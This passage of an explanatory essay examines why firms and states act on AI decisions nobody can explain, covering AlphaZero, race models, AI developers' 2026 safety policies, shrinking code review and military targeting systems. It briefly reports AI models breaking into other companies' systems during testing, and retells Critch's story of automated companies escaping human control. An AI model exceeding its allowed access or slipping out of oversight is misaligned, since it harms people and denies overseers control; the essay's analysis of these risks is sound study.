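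The players' combined share of correct answers, meaning those that matched AlphaZero's move, rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could have affected the scores. The first round may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. The team also filtered for ideas that another program could learn, so the results don't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

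Some of the moves could be explained afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's idea was hard to find but takes only a few sentences to explain. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost.

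Schut and colleagues found it difficult to put the underlying concepts into words without oversimplifying them. The players learned from examples, and afterwards they still missed more than half of the puzzles. If their improvement was real, they had gained some ability to recognise a good move before seeing its result, whether or not they could say why it was good. This is close to the looser standard of understanding that Dai suggested to Christiano.

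### Move 37 and Go since 2016

Go players have had ten years to study move 37, and it no longer looks so strange. A recent version of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, gives it a probability of about 25% before doing any search, which makes it close to an obvious candidate for a modern program. The sequences that follow it are not especially complicated, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting arrangement of stones will be valuable 50 or 100 moves later. Strong players develop that judgement mostly through practice, and they can explain the move only in fairly general terms.

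KataGo also rates other moves in the position as about equally good. If that is right, move 37 belonged to something like a Rashomon set of moves, and AlphaGo could have played a more conventional move that was almost as good. So the most famous example of an opaque action is poor evidence that the best actions have to be opaque.

Human play has changed a great deal since then, and it has probably improved. Players have adopted many opening sequences from programs and dropped others. When an updated AlphaGo later won 60 games in a row against humans, many of its opponents were already far behind after the opening, by the standards of today's programs. Players who have trained with programs would probably avoid some of those early mistakes. But small opening advantages rarely decide games between humans, so the greater benefit may be that a program can show people their errors immediately.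 Better play also doesn't prove better understanding. Some amateurs avoid an old sequence only because they have heard that programs rate it badly.

### Long proofs and new ideas

A proof can be hard to follow because it is long or because it uses ideas that the reader lacks. The second case is closer to what Kim means by M − H.

Much of the mathematics that AI systems had produced by autumn 2026 seems to be of the long kind. Some close observers describe the results, including OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as counterexamples and other constructions that are very laborious to assemble but use known pieces and methods. On this view, a mathematician with the right background can quickly see what the system did. An AI result on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, seemed to come out of nowhere because readers could not see the reasoning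 that led to it. This is informal opinion, and later systems may work differently. Even if they do, new ideas have always taken time to learn, and mathematicians can also need months to understand great work by the best of their human colleagues.

### Why a late explanation still matters

Some proposals are hard to understand only because nobody has explained the reason for them. The tank commander could understand her system's advice in a minute, and an engineer could follow the two-tile chip repair almost as quickly.

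Other explanations take work to find. In 2003, researchers shifted two holes at the ends of a tiny cavity that traps light, and it held the light ten times better. The researchers had an explanation, but Lalanne and Miller think it did not reveal the mechanism. A year later, Lalanne and two colleagues found that the cavity improved because the light moved more slowly inside it and the shifted holes eased the light's passage into the surrounding mirrors. Engineers could then use the same principles in other devices.

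Sometimes people get only an outline of an explanation, as with move 37 and the maps of sensitive pixels. Ignacio Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, points out that engineers who can't fully explain a system's decisions can still describe its data, tests and error rates. These descriptions help an overseer judge how reliable the system is, but they don't explain why a particular action should work.

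It is much harder to show that an action has no explanation people could ever follow. A failed attempt to explain it may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough. Kim says that none of the experts ever learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, but each grandmaster had a different set, so only one person had tried to learn each idea. The evidence supports the claim that some very good actions will be opaque when someone has to decide whether to take them, but it gives much less reason to think that they must stay opaque or that every good alternative will be opaque too.

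A delay in explaining an AI system's actions can be enough to put a firm at a disadvantage to its rivals. Suppose the system finds a change every month that cuts production costs by 1%, and each change takes a year to explain. A firm that waits for the explanations will eventually adopt every change, but it will always be twelve changes behind a rival that adopts them immediately, and its costs will stay about 13% higher. A lag of this length is plausible, since Kim says that coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching top chess players one new thing.

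How much the delay matters depends on the time available. Sixteen minutes spent reading a chip layout makes little difference when manufacturing takes weeks. A ship's defence system that has to fire within seconds can't wait that long, however simple the explanation.

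## Why would competition lead firms and states to use them anyway?

A firm that waits for explanations can stay a year behind a rival that doesn't, so it has a reason to stop waiting. The worry about move 37 depends on a stronger claim, that firms will act on AI decisions no one can explain even when doing so leaves all of them worse off and harms other people. A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

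### Two firms and a choice

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each decides whether to use only actions that somebody can explain or to use opaque ones as well. If both make the same choice, they split the market and each earns 10. If only one uses opaque actions, it takes customers from the other and earns 15, while the other earns 5. Each firm that uses opaque actions causes expected harm of 8, because of side content nobody has examined. The firm bears 1 of this itself, perhaps through lost customers or a lawsuit, and people outside both firms bear the other 7.

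| Choices | Firm A ends with | Firm B ends with | Outsiders bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explained | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A opaque, B explained | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| A explained, B opaque | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Both opaque | 9 | 9 | 14 |

If B uses only explained actions, A gets 10 by doing the same and 14 by using opaque ones. If B uses opaque actions, A gets 5 with explained actions and 9 with opaque ones. A therefore gains 4 from opaque actions whatever B does. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms use opaque actions and end with 9 each instead of 10, and outsiders bear 14.

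The firms lose only 2 between them, so an agreement to use explained actions would be worth just 1 to each firm, although it would save everyone else 14. This gives the firms the least reason to work for the agreement, even though they are best placed to make it.

The result changes if the firms bear more of the harm. Let b be the part of the 8 in harm that a firm bears when it uses opaque actions. If its rival uses explained actions, the firm gets 15 − b from opaque actions and 10 from explained ones. If its rival uses opaque actions, the payoffs are 10 − b and 5, respectively. Whatever its rival does, the firm will therefore choose opaque actions if b is below 5 and explained actions if b is above 5. Liability law is one way to raise b.

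The threshold is 5 because a lone user gains 5. If an explained action did nearly as well, so that a lone user gained only 0.5, bearing 1 of the harm would be enough to deter firms. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how often good explained alternatives exist, which the evidence from chips, chess and Go does not settle.

Real firms also compete with each other more than once. Suppose both have been using explained actions and one switches. It gains 4 in the first round. If its rival then switches too, the first firm gets 1 less in every later round than it did before switching, so four of those rounds cancel the gain. Two patient firms could therefore keep to explained actions without a contract. But each would have to notice when the other stopped, and it is easier to see a competitor's prices than to find out whether anyone there understood the decision behind them.

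### The pressure does not come only from rivals

In the game, opaque actions only move customers from one firm to the other, but real ones can create value, as the Princeton amplifier did. Suppose that opaque actions also save each firm that uses them 3 in costs. A firm with no rivals would then use them, since it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the harm. It would stop if it had to bear more than 3. A firm with a rival gains the same 3 plus the 5 in sales that it wins or avoids losing, so it would stop only if it had to bear more than 8, which is the total harm. With these numbers, firms want to use opaque actions even without competition, but competition makes them much harder to deter.

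In the 2018 interview where he described the particle accelerator, Christiano called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem with AI. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, he said, anyone who wanted to take things slowly could live on what they had and ignore how fast others were moving. But most resources are still unclaimed, so a country ten years ahead in technology will end up with more of them, even if it never fights anyone. He then qualified this by saying that most people want nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no competitors. His rough guess was that the problem might be a third as large without competition.

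He was talking about AI safety in general rather than opaque actions, and he did not say how he arrived at a third. Still, even though he mostly blames competition, he expects a substantial problem without it.

Waiting for human approval also slows the work. Suppose a system can choose an action and carry it out in one second, but a reviewer needs ten minutes to approve it. If the reviewer checks every action in turn, the work takes about 600 times as long. Some AI researchers expect this delay to matter most once systems make better strategic decisions than people do, because a company or army that lets its system act alone will then be faster than one that supervises closely, and no less competent. They see high-frequency trading as an early case, although trading programs choose only from a narrow range of predefined actions.

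As with the ship's defence system, a clear explanation would not remove this disadvantage, because somebody would still need time to read it. Faster checking or an agreement among rivals to wait would help.

### Spreading a risk that nobody chose

A risky method can also spread without anyone deciding to take the risk. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a market selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever their reasoning or motives. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might call them wise even though they chose it by luck.

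Alchian also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than careful ones who gather facts. A firm that insists on explanations spends resources gathering facts.

Suppose 100 firms start out the same size, and 50 of them happen to buy software that makes opaque decisions. Those 50 grow by 10% a year and the others by 2%, but each of the 50 also has a 1% chance every year of a disaster that closes it. After ten years, about 45 of the 50 should still be in business, with about two thirds of the market between them. This can happen even if no manager judged that the growth was worth the danger, or even knew about the danger.

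The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how firms sustain and copy successful behaviour. If a firm succeeds by accident, its competitors can't learn what it did right. This problem seems less serious for AI, because a firm can buy the same software as a successful competitor and copy its decisions without understanding them. Winter also pointed out that selection is weak where competition is weak. This still applies to AI, so a firm with loyal customers or a patent may be able to avoid acting on AI decisions that no one can explain for years.

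*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), includes a story that takes this kind of selection to its extreme. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Their stated aim is to produce as much as possible, but a large set of opaque parameters, trained to give good business results, actually guides them. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people are sure that the companies are not serving human interests, society depends on the companies too much to stop them. The web eventually uses up resources that people need to live.

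Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what, but the ending stays the same. Engineers automate their work before managers do, or banks automate to avoid losing business to digital currencies. In another version, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow richer, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on and that person catches up. In such a world, persuading a single company to hold back would achieve little. Critch thinks people should also try to reduce the competitive pressure, although he leaves open how much would be tolerable.

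Critch assumes that firms which decline to act on opaque decisions fall behind, so the story is no evidence that they do. It does suggest that replacing the people in charge might not change the outcome.

Critch also describes a war between two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons. Both threaten to destroy any attacker, and one day a system falsely reports an attack. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people must give the order, but the result is the same because they have instructions to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. They oversee the system in name only, since they can't check the report in the time they have.

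### A model of a race to be first

States often compete to be first with a weapon or technology, and coming second may be worth very little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, another team's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

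Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. In that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the team loses ε/n.

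In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

and a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

With µ and the enmity e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 3/5 for five. Raising µ also lowers the risk, because the race then depends more on skill and a team gains less by cutting precautions. Similarly, a firm should be able to wait for explanations if its success depends mostly on things other than taking opaque actions.

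Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. With µ and e at 1, two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's face a 1/2 chance of disaster. The chance rises to 2/3 if each team knows its own capabilities, and stays there if each also knows the other's. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and having more teams in the race makes a weak team less likely to win.

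The teams in this model have more reason to be careful than the two firms in the game, because a disaster is as bad for the winner as for anyone else, and no team can leave most of the harm to outsiders. They still cut precautions because each cut improves their chance of beating a rival they don't want to lose to. So making a state bear all the harm from its mistakes may not be enough to keep it careful if it thinks losing would be just as bad.

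Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner and no chance to learn from small accidents. Firms and states usually face a long series of smaller choices about whether to act on AI decisions that no one can explain, and they can change course after a bad result if they notice and survive it. The model's findings are derived from assumptions, without data on how real teams behave.

### What AI developers did in 2026

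AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how much safety work to finish before training or releasing a new model. In 2026, Anthropic prepared to give in to competitive pressure but later held back.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

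Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

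Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic was preparing for competitive pressure that it expected, and it wrote in the policy that a situation in which one developer pauses and the others race ahead "has not yet arisen". It said it was concerned about the safety of the world rather than its own profits, but both would have given it a reason to drop the promise, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

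Competitors can also push each other towards more caution. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. Anthropic later introduced stricter safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so alone and at reasonable cost. In April 2026, the company added that it might pause in other situations too. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing", which commits it to very little.

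Anthropic did hold back later in the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown in September, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company and several other leading developers also signed a commitment to police their own models.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News, it also postponed early training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" and said that no particular danger had prompted the six-week postponement. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new shareholders to answer to.

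These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution. One possible reason, suggested by the game, is that after AI models broke into other companies' systems during testing earlier in 2026, a developer could expect to bear more of the harm from its next mistake. Holding back may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because it could go on selling the models it had already released and the shared commitment gave it some reason to expect caution from its rivals.

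All of these cases concern whole models rather than single actions. A bank that already has a model must still decide whether to follow its advice on a particular loan, whatever the developer does about the next release. Amodei could also point to the break-ins during testing when he called for caution. An overseer considering an opaque action with an excellent record has no comparable evidence of danger, and so has a much weaker case for giving up the benefit.

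### When people expect a race

Anthropic changed its policy because of what it thought competitors might do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, object to talk of an AI race because it encourages expectations like this. They accept that such talk reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a few talented researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI. But they think the talk is dangerous in itself and can help bring the race about. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety, and rivals that see this have a reason to do the same. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) similarly argues that the real danger among states is a perceived race that leads everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

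Whether stories can have this effect depends on the payoffs. In the original game, opaque actions are better for a firm whatever its rival does, so reassuring it about what its rival will do would not change its choice.

With slightly different numbers, each firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a lone user of opaque actions earns 13 instead of 15, and each user bears 4 of the harm instead of 1. If its rival uses explained actions, a firm now gets 10 with explained actions and 9 with opaque ones. If its rival uses opaque actions, the firm gets 5 with explained actions and 6 with opaque ones. The firms end with 10 each if both expect restraint and 6 each if both expect a race. A firm will use opaque actions if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to use them, so firms can start a race just because they are convinced one is coming.

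Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would make sense in this second game, because a company that expects others to be careful gains by being careful too. In the first game, it would give up 4 by keeping the promise. It might keep it anyway if it cares enough about outsiders, so the promise alone doesn't show which game the companies think they are in.

Anthropic builds leading models partly to show that responsible development is possible and to encourage others to copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this strategy also encourages them to copy Anthropic's speed, and that the safety practices are still far from adequate.

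Better expectations would not reduce the pressures that don't depend on rivals. A firm that saves money with opaque actions will want to use them even if it trusts its competitors completely, and checking each action will still take time.

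## Are firms and armed forces already acting on decisions they cannot explain?

Games and models can show that firms and states have a reason to act on AI decisions that no one can explain, but not that they do so. In some apparent examples, the decision is opaque. In others, nobody has taken the time to read it, or its maker understands it but keeps the reasons secret. Unread decisions also become opaque if there are too many to read in time.

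### Code that nobody reads

The best measurements come from software, because companies record who wrote each change to a program and who checked it. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged (added to the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

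The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

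By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. It was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
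| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. About 99 of those had no human reviewer, compared with 11 of the original 100. People were examining more changes than before, but the volume grew faster. The number that drew a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to about 65.

Reviewers didn't treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

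The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. These measures can miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate also became less informative late in the study because the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

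No one had read most of this code, but a competent engineer could presumably have understood any one of the 99 unreviewed changes. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which counted the extra output but not the loss of review that came with its plan.

### The same pattern in other projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at public AI projects run by 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with the nine months to June 2026. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. But the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its 2024 level for those pull requests, and to 36% for pull requests that did show signs of AI use.

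Reviewers may still have been making as much effort as before. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. So the figures are consistent with the same amount of human attention spread over nearly three times as much code.

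People were least likely to review code from 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. They reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, although the share fell less among projects that stayed active throughout.

Other studies of public projects give a mixed picture. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Projects that do skip reviews seem to do so selectively: they merged 69% of AI agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of their bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged AI agents' pull requests faster than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average.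 In *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, most pull requests written by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Among these contributors, those who did not own the code they were changing had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

These results can all be true at once, partly because the studies count differently. If 99 projects each review all ten of their pull requests and one large project merges 5,000 without review, the median project reviews every pull request, but more than 80% of all pull requests are merged without review.

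Companies that build AI may be further along. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague of his said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Under the definition Anthropic uses, a person supervises that work and approves the results, but does not have to understand them.

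These remarks and reports come from companies that sell AI and have a reason to make it sound capable. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. They too have a reason to stress the problem, because they want companies to test whether staff understand the work they approve, but their argument fits the figures from He and colleagues.

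A company that stops reading its code may also have fewer staff who can read it after a few years. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI left them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and did not make them much faster on average.

### A million lines in eleven days

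Bun is a widely used tool for running programs written in JavaScript. Until 2026, most of it was written in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of these bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in eleven days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

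Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw the new code without the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, about 64 copies worked at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that the first complete translation took two days and did not compile, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours.

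When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner usually changed their instructions and let them redo the work. He merged the result once it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. The tests made more than a million checks, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading it at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner read "a lot" of the code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies. He relied on those reviewers and the tests for the rest.

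This makes the port a clear case of accepting work based on its results, but not of accepting an action no one can explain. Every line was meant to do what the corresponding Zig did, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new. The new code could also be checked against the old program, an independent standard of correctness that a new chip design or battle plan would lack.

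Even so, the tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked before the port stopped working after it. One came from a check that looked almost the same in both languages. The instruction inside the check always ran in Zig, but in Rust it ran only in the version that developers use for testing, not in the one that users install. This broke, for some users, a feature that updates web pages while a programmer edits them. Another regression cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

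Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs. After 2,000 builds of one project, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. He did not release it generally as soon as he had merged it, and the team added security reviews and automated tests that feed it unusual input. Anthropic started using the new version in its own coding tool in June. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program (Willison, 2026).

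Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the model he used, so his account also promotes his employer's product. The method may also have suited this port unusually well, because few projects have such thorough tests.

### Trades too fast to check

Automated trading is an older example. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two federal agencies that regulate US securities and futures markets published a joint reconstruction of the events that September.

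At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At about 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their total holdings. The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

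The selling program was easy to understand, since its rule can be described in one sentence. The company accepted the rule in advance, and the program then made thousands of sales that nobody reviewed. The danger came from its interactions with other programs, which its users had not foreseen and had no time to work out. The episode lasted less than an hour, and the agencies needed almost five months to reconstruct it.

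The crash is therefore good evidence that firms will let machines act faster than people can check, but not that they will act on reasoning nobody can follow. Some trading firms now use machine learning, and many of the resulting trades may well be opaque. Because these firms keep their methods secret, outsiders cannot tell how many.

### Cars that steer by neural network

Self-driving cars are a clearer example of decisions that are hard to explain. A car can use separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route, and engineers can inspect what each one passes to the next. An end-to-end system instead uses a neural network trained to turn camera images more or less directly into steering and speed. If the car swerves, engineers can examine the recorded images and the network's output, but they may not be able to tell why it swerved. Someone supervising from the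 driver's seat can take over, but has to judge the swerve by what the car does.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites Tesla's use of an opaque driving system, despite repeated safety controversies, as evidence that competition overrides the case for explanations. Tesla's choice shows that a large company will use such a system on public roads, but not that competition is the reason. Even without rivals, Tesla might have chosen this design because it expected the cars to drive better.

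Tran also treats secrecy as part of the same problem. Leading AI companies withhold their models' designs and training data, and she notes that openly available language models have lagged five to twelve months behind private ones. Companies have a competitive reason to keep this information from rivals. But a company may understand the system it keeps secret, so secrecy is weak evidence that it acts on decisions it can't explain.

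### Should a commander follow advice she cannot understand?

Simpson argues that commanders can have a duty to follow opaque advice, starting from what a commander can know. If a recommendation contradicts the accepted principles of military planning, she can't use those principles to judge whether it is brilliant or foolish. She has only information about how reliable the system is in general.

Simpson argues that the job of judging the system's reliability belongs mainly to the people who developed, tested and authorised it, not to the commander. If the commander uses it as they instructed and the plan fails, most of any blame should fall on them, and there may be none if the expected benefits justified the risk. The commander also loses her claim to praise if the plan succeeds. This applies to ordinary recommendations as well as surprising ones, and Simpson expects it to bring an end to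 the heroic general.

Simpson then considers whether the commander could refuse to follow the system's plans because she values having reasons. A patient can reject a computer's recommended treatment on those grounds because the patient bears the risk, but the commander would be risking other people's lives. Soldiers accept danger when they enlist, and in return their superiors must expose them to no more of it than the campaign requires. He concludes that she has a duty to comply if the system's plans achieve more with fewer losses and her own forces know this.

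It matters a great deal whether they can know this, and Simpson himself gives reasons for doubt. A commander can train with a system many times before a war, but not against her real enemy, whose behaviour the system has to predict. The enemy will also change its tactics, which makes the system's earlier record less informative. Even after a battle, nobody can observe how the rejected plan would have gone.

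A system can also have a good overall record but perform poorly on the advice that needs trust. Suppose it gives 950 conventional recommendations, of which 900 are right, and 50 surprising ones, of which 20 are right. It is right 92% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when its advice is surprising. To establish the duty that Simpson describes, an army would need to know how well the system does on surprising advice, and it would have far fewer examples to learn from.

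Simpson's view of blame could also make opaque advice more attractive. In the two-firm game, a firm becomes more likely to use opaque actions as its share of the resulting harm falls. Similarly, a commander who expects no blame for following the system, but heavy blame for ignoring it and failing, has a strong personal reason to follow it. Simpson would hold the authorising institution responsible, but that works only if someone can hold the institution to account during or after a war.

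### What armed forces use now

Simpson writes mostly about what commanders will probably face in future, and there is much less public evidence about what they do now. His best example of AI tactics that people avoid comes from simulated dogfights, in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. The AI favoured shooting while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which human pilots are not allowed to practise because they might collide. But it is easy to understand why the tactic worked, and nobody's life depended on accepting it.

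Armed forces have bought AI systems to support real decisions. In 2025, NATO acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps headquarters with planning and targeting. The purchase shows that commanders want such help, but not that they follow advice they can't understand. An analyst can look at a satellite image to check whether a system has marked a vehicle correctly, but might have no similar way to check a whole plan that a system recommends.

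In April 2024, the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the system's lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. After that, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools to help analysts.

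If the officers' account is right, the army relied on a measured success rate and didn't read the reasons in individual cases. Reading them might not have helped much, because a score that combines many weak signals can be hard to assess even with plenty of time. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 people marked by mistake. The system is also secret, so outsiders can't check any of this.

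The use of fully autonomous weapons is even harder to document, because an observer usually can't tell from a strike whether a person approved it. Several countries have reportedly deployed weapons with autonomous capabilities, but Simpson notes that it is not publicly known whether one has ever killed a person without human involvement. A United Nations report suggested that Turkish drones in Libya had been programmed to attack on their own, but the manufacturer denied that they could.

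US policy distinguishes between weapons that act without further human intervention and those whose operators can step in. This distinction matters for control, but it does not establish whether operators understand the weapon's decisions. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target is involved in every decision but may be unable to judge them.

### What the public would accept

Customers or voters might hold firms and armies back if they refused to accept decisions without explanations. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, through seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. Across many uses, participants preferred AI systems when people could understand how they reached decisions. They considered this understanding more important when the stakes were high or the system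 allocated something scarce.

When participants had to choose between accuracy and interpretability, however, they prioritized accuracy, most strongly in the cases where they had said that understanding mattered most. This makes some sense, because if a system is deciding who gets a life-saving treatment, people want to know its reasons but care even more that it decides correctly.

Citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explanations cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other fields. Jurors who favoured accuracy cited its effects on individuals and society. Those who favoured explanations said that people could use them to improve their future prospects, and that explanations helped expose bias.

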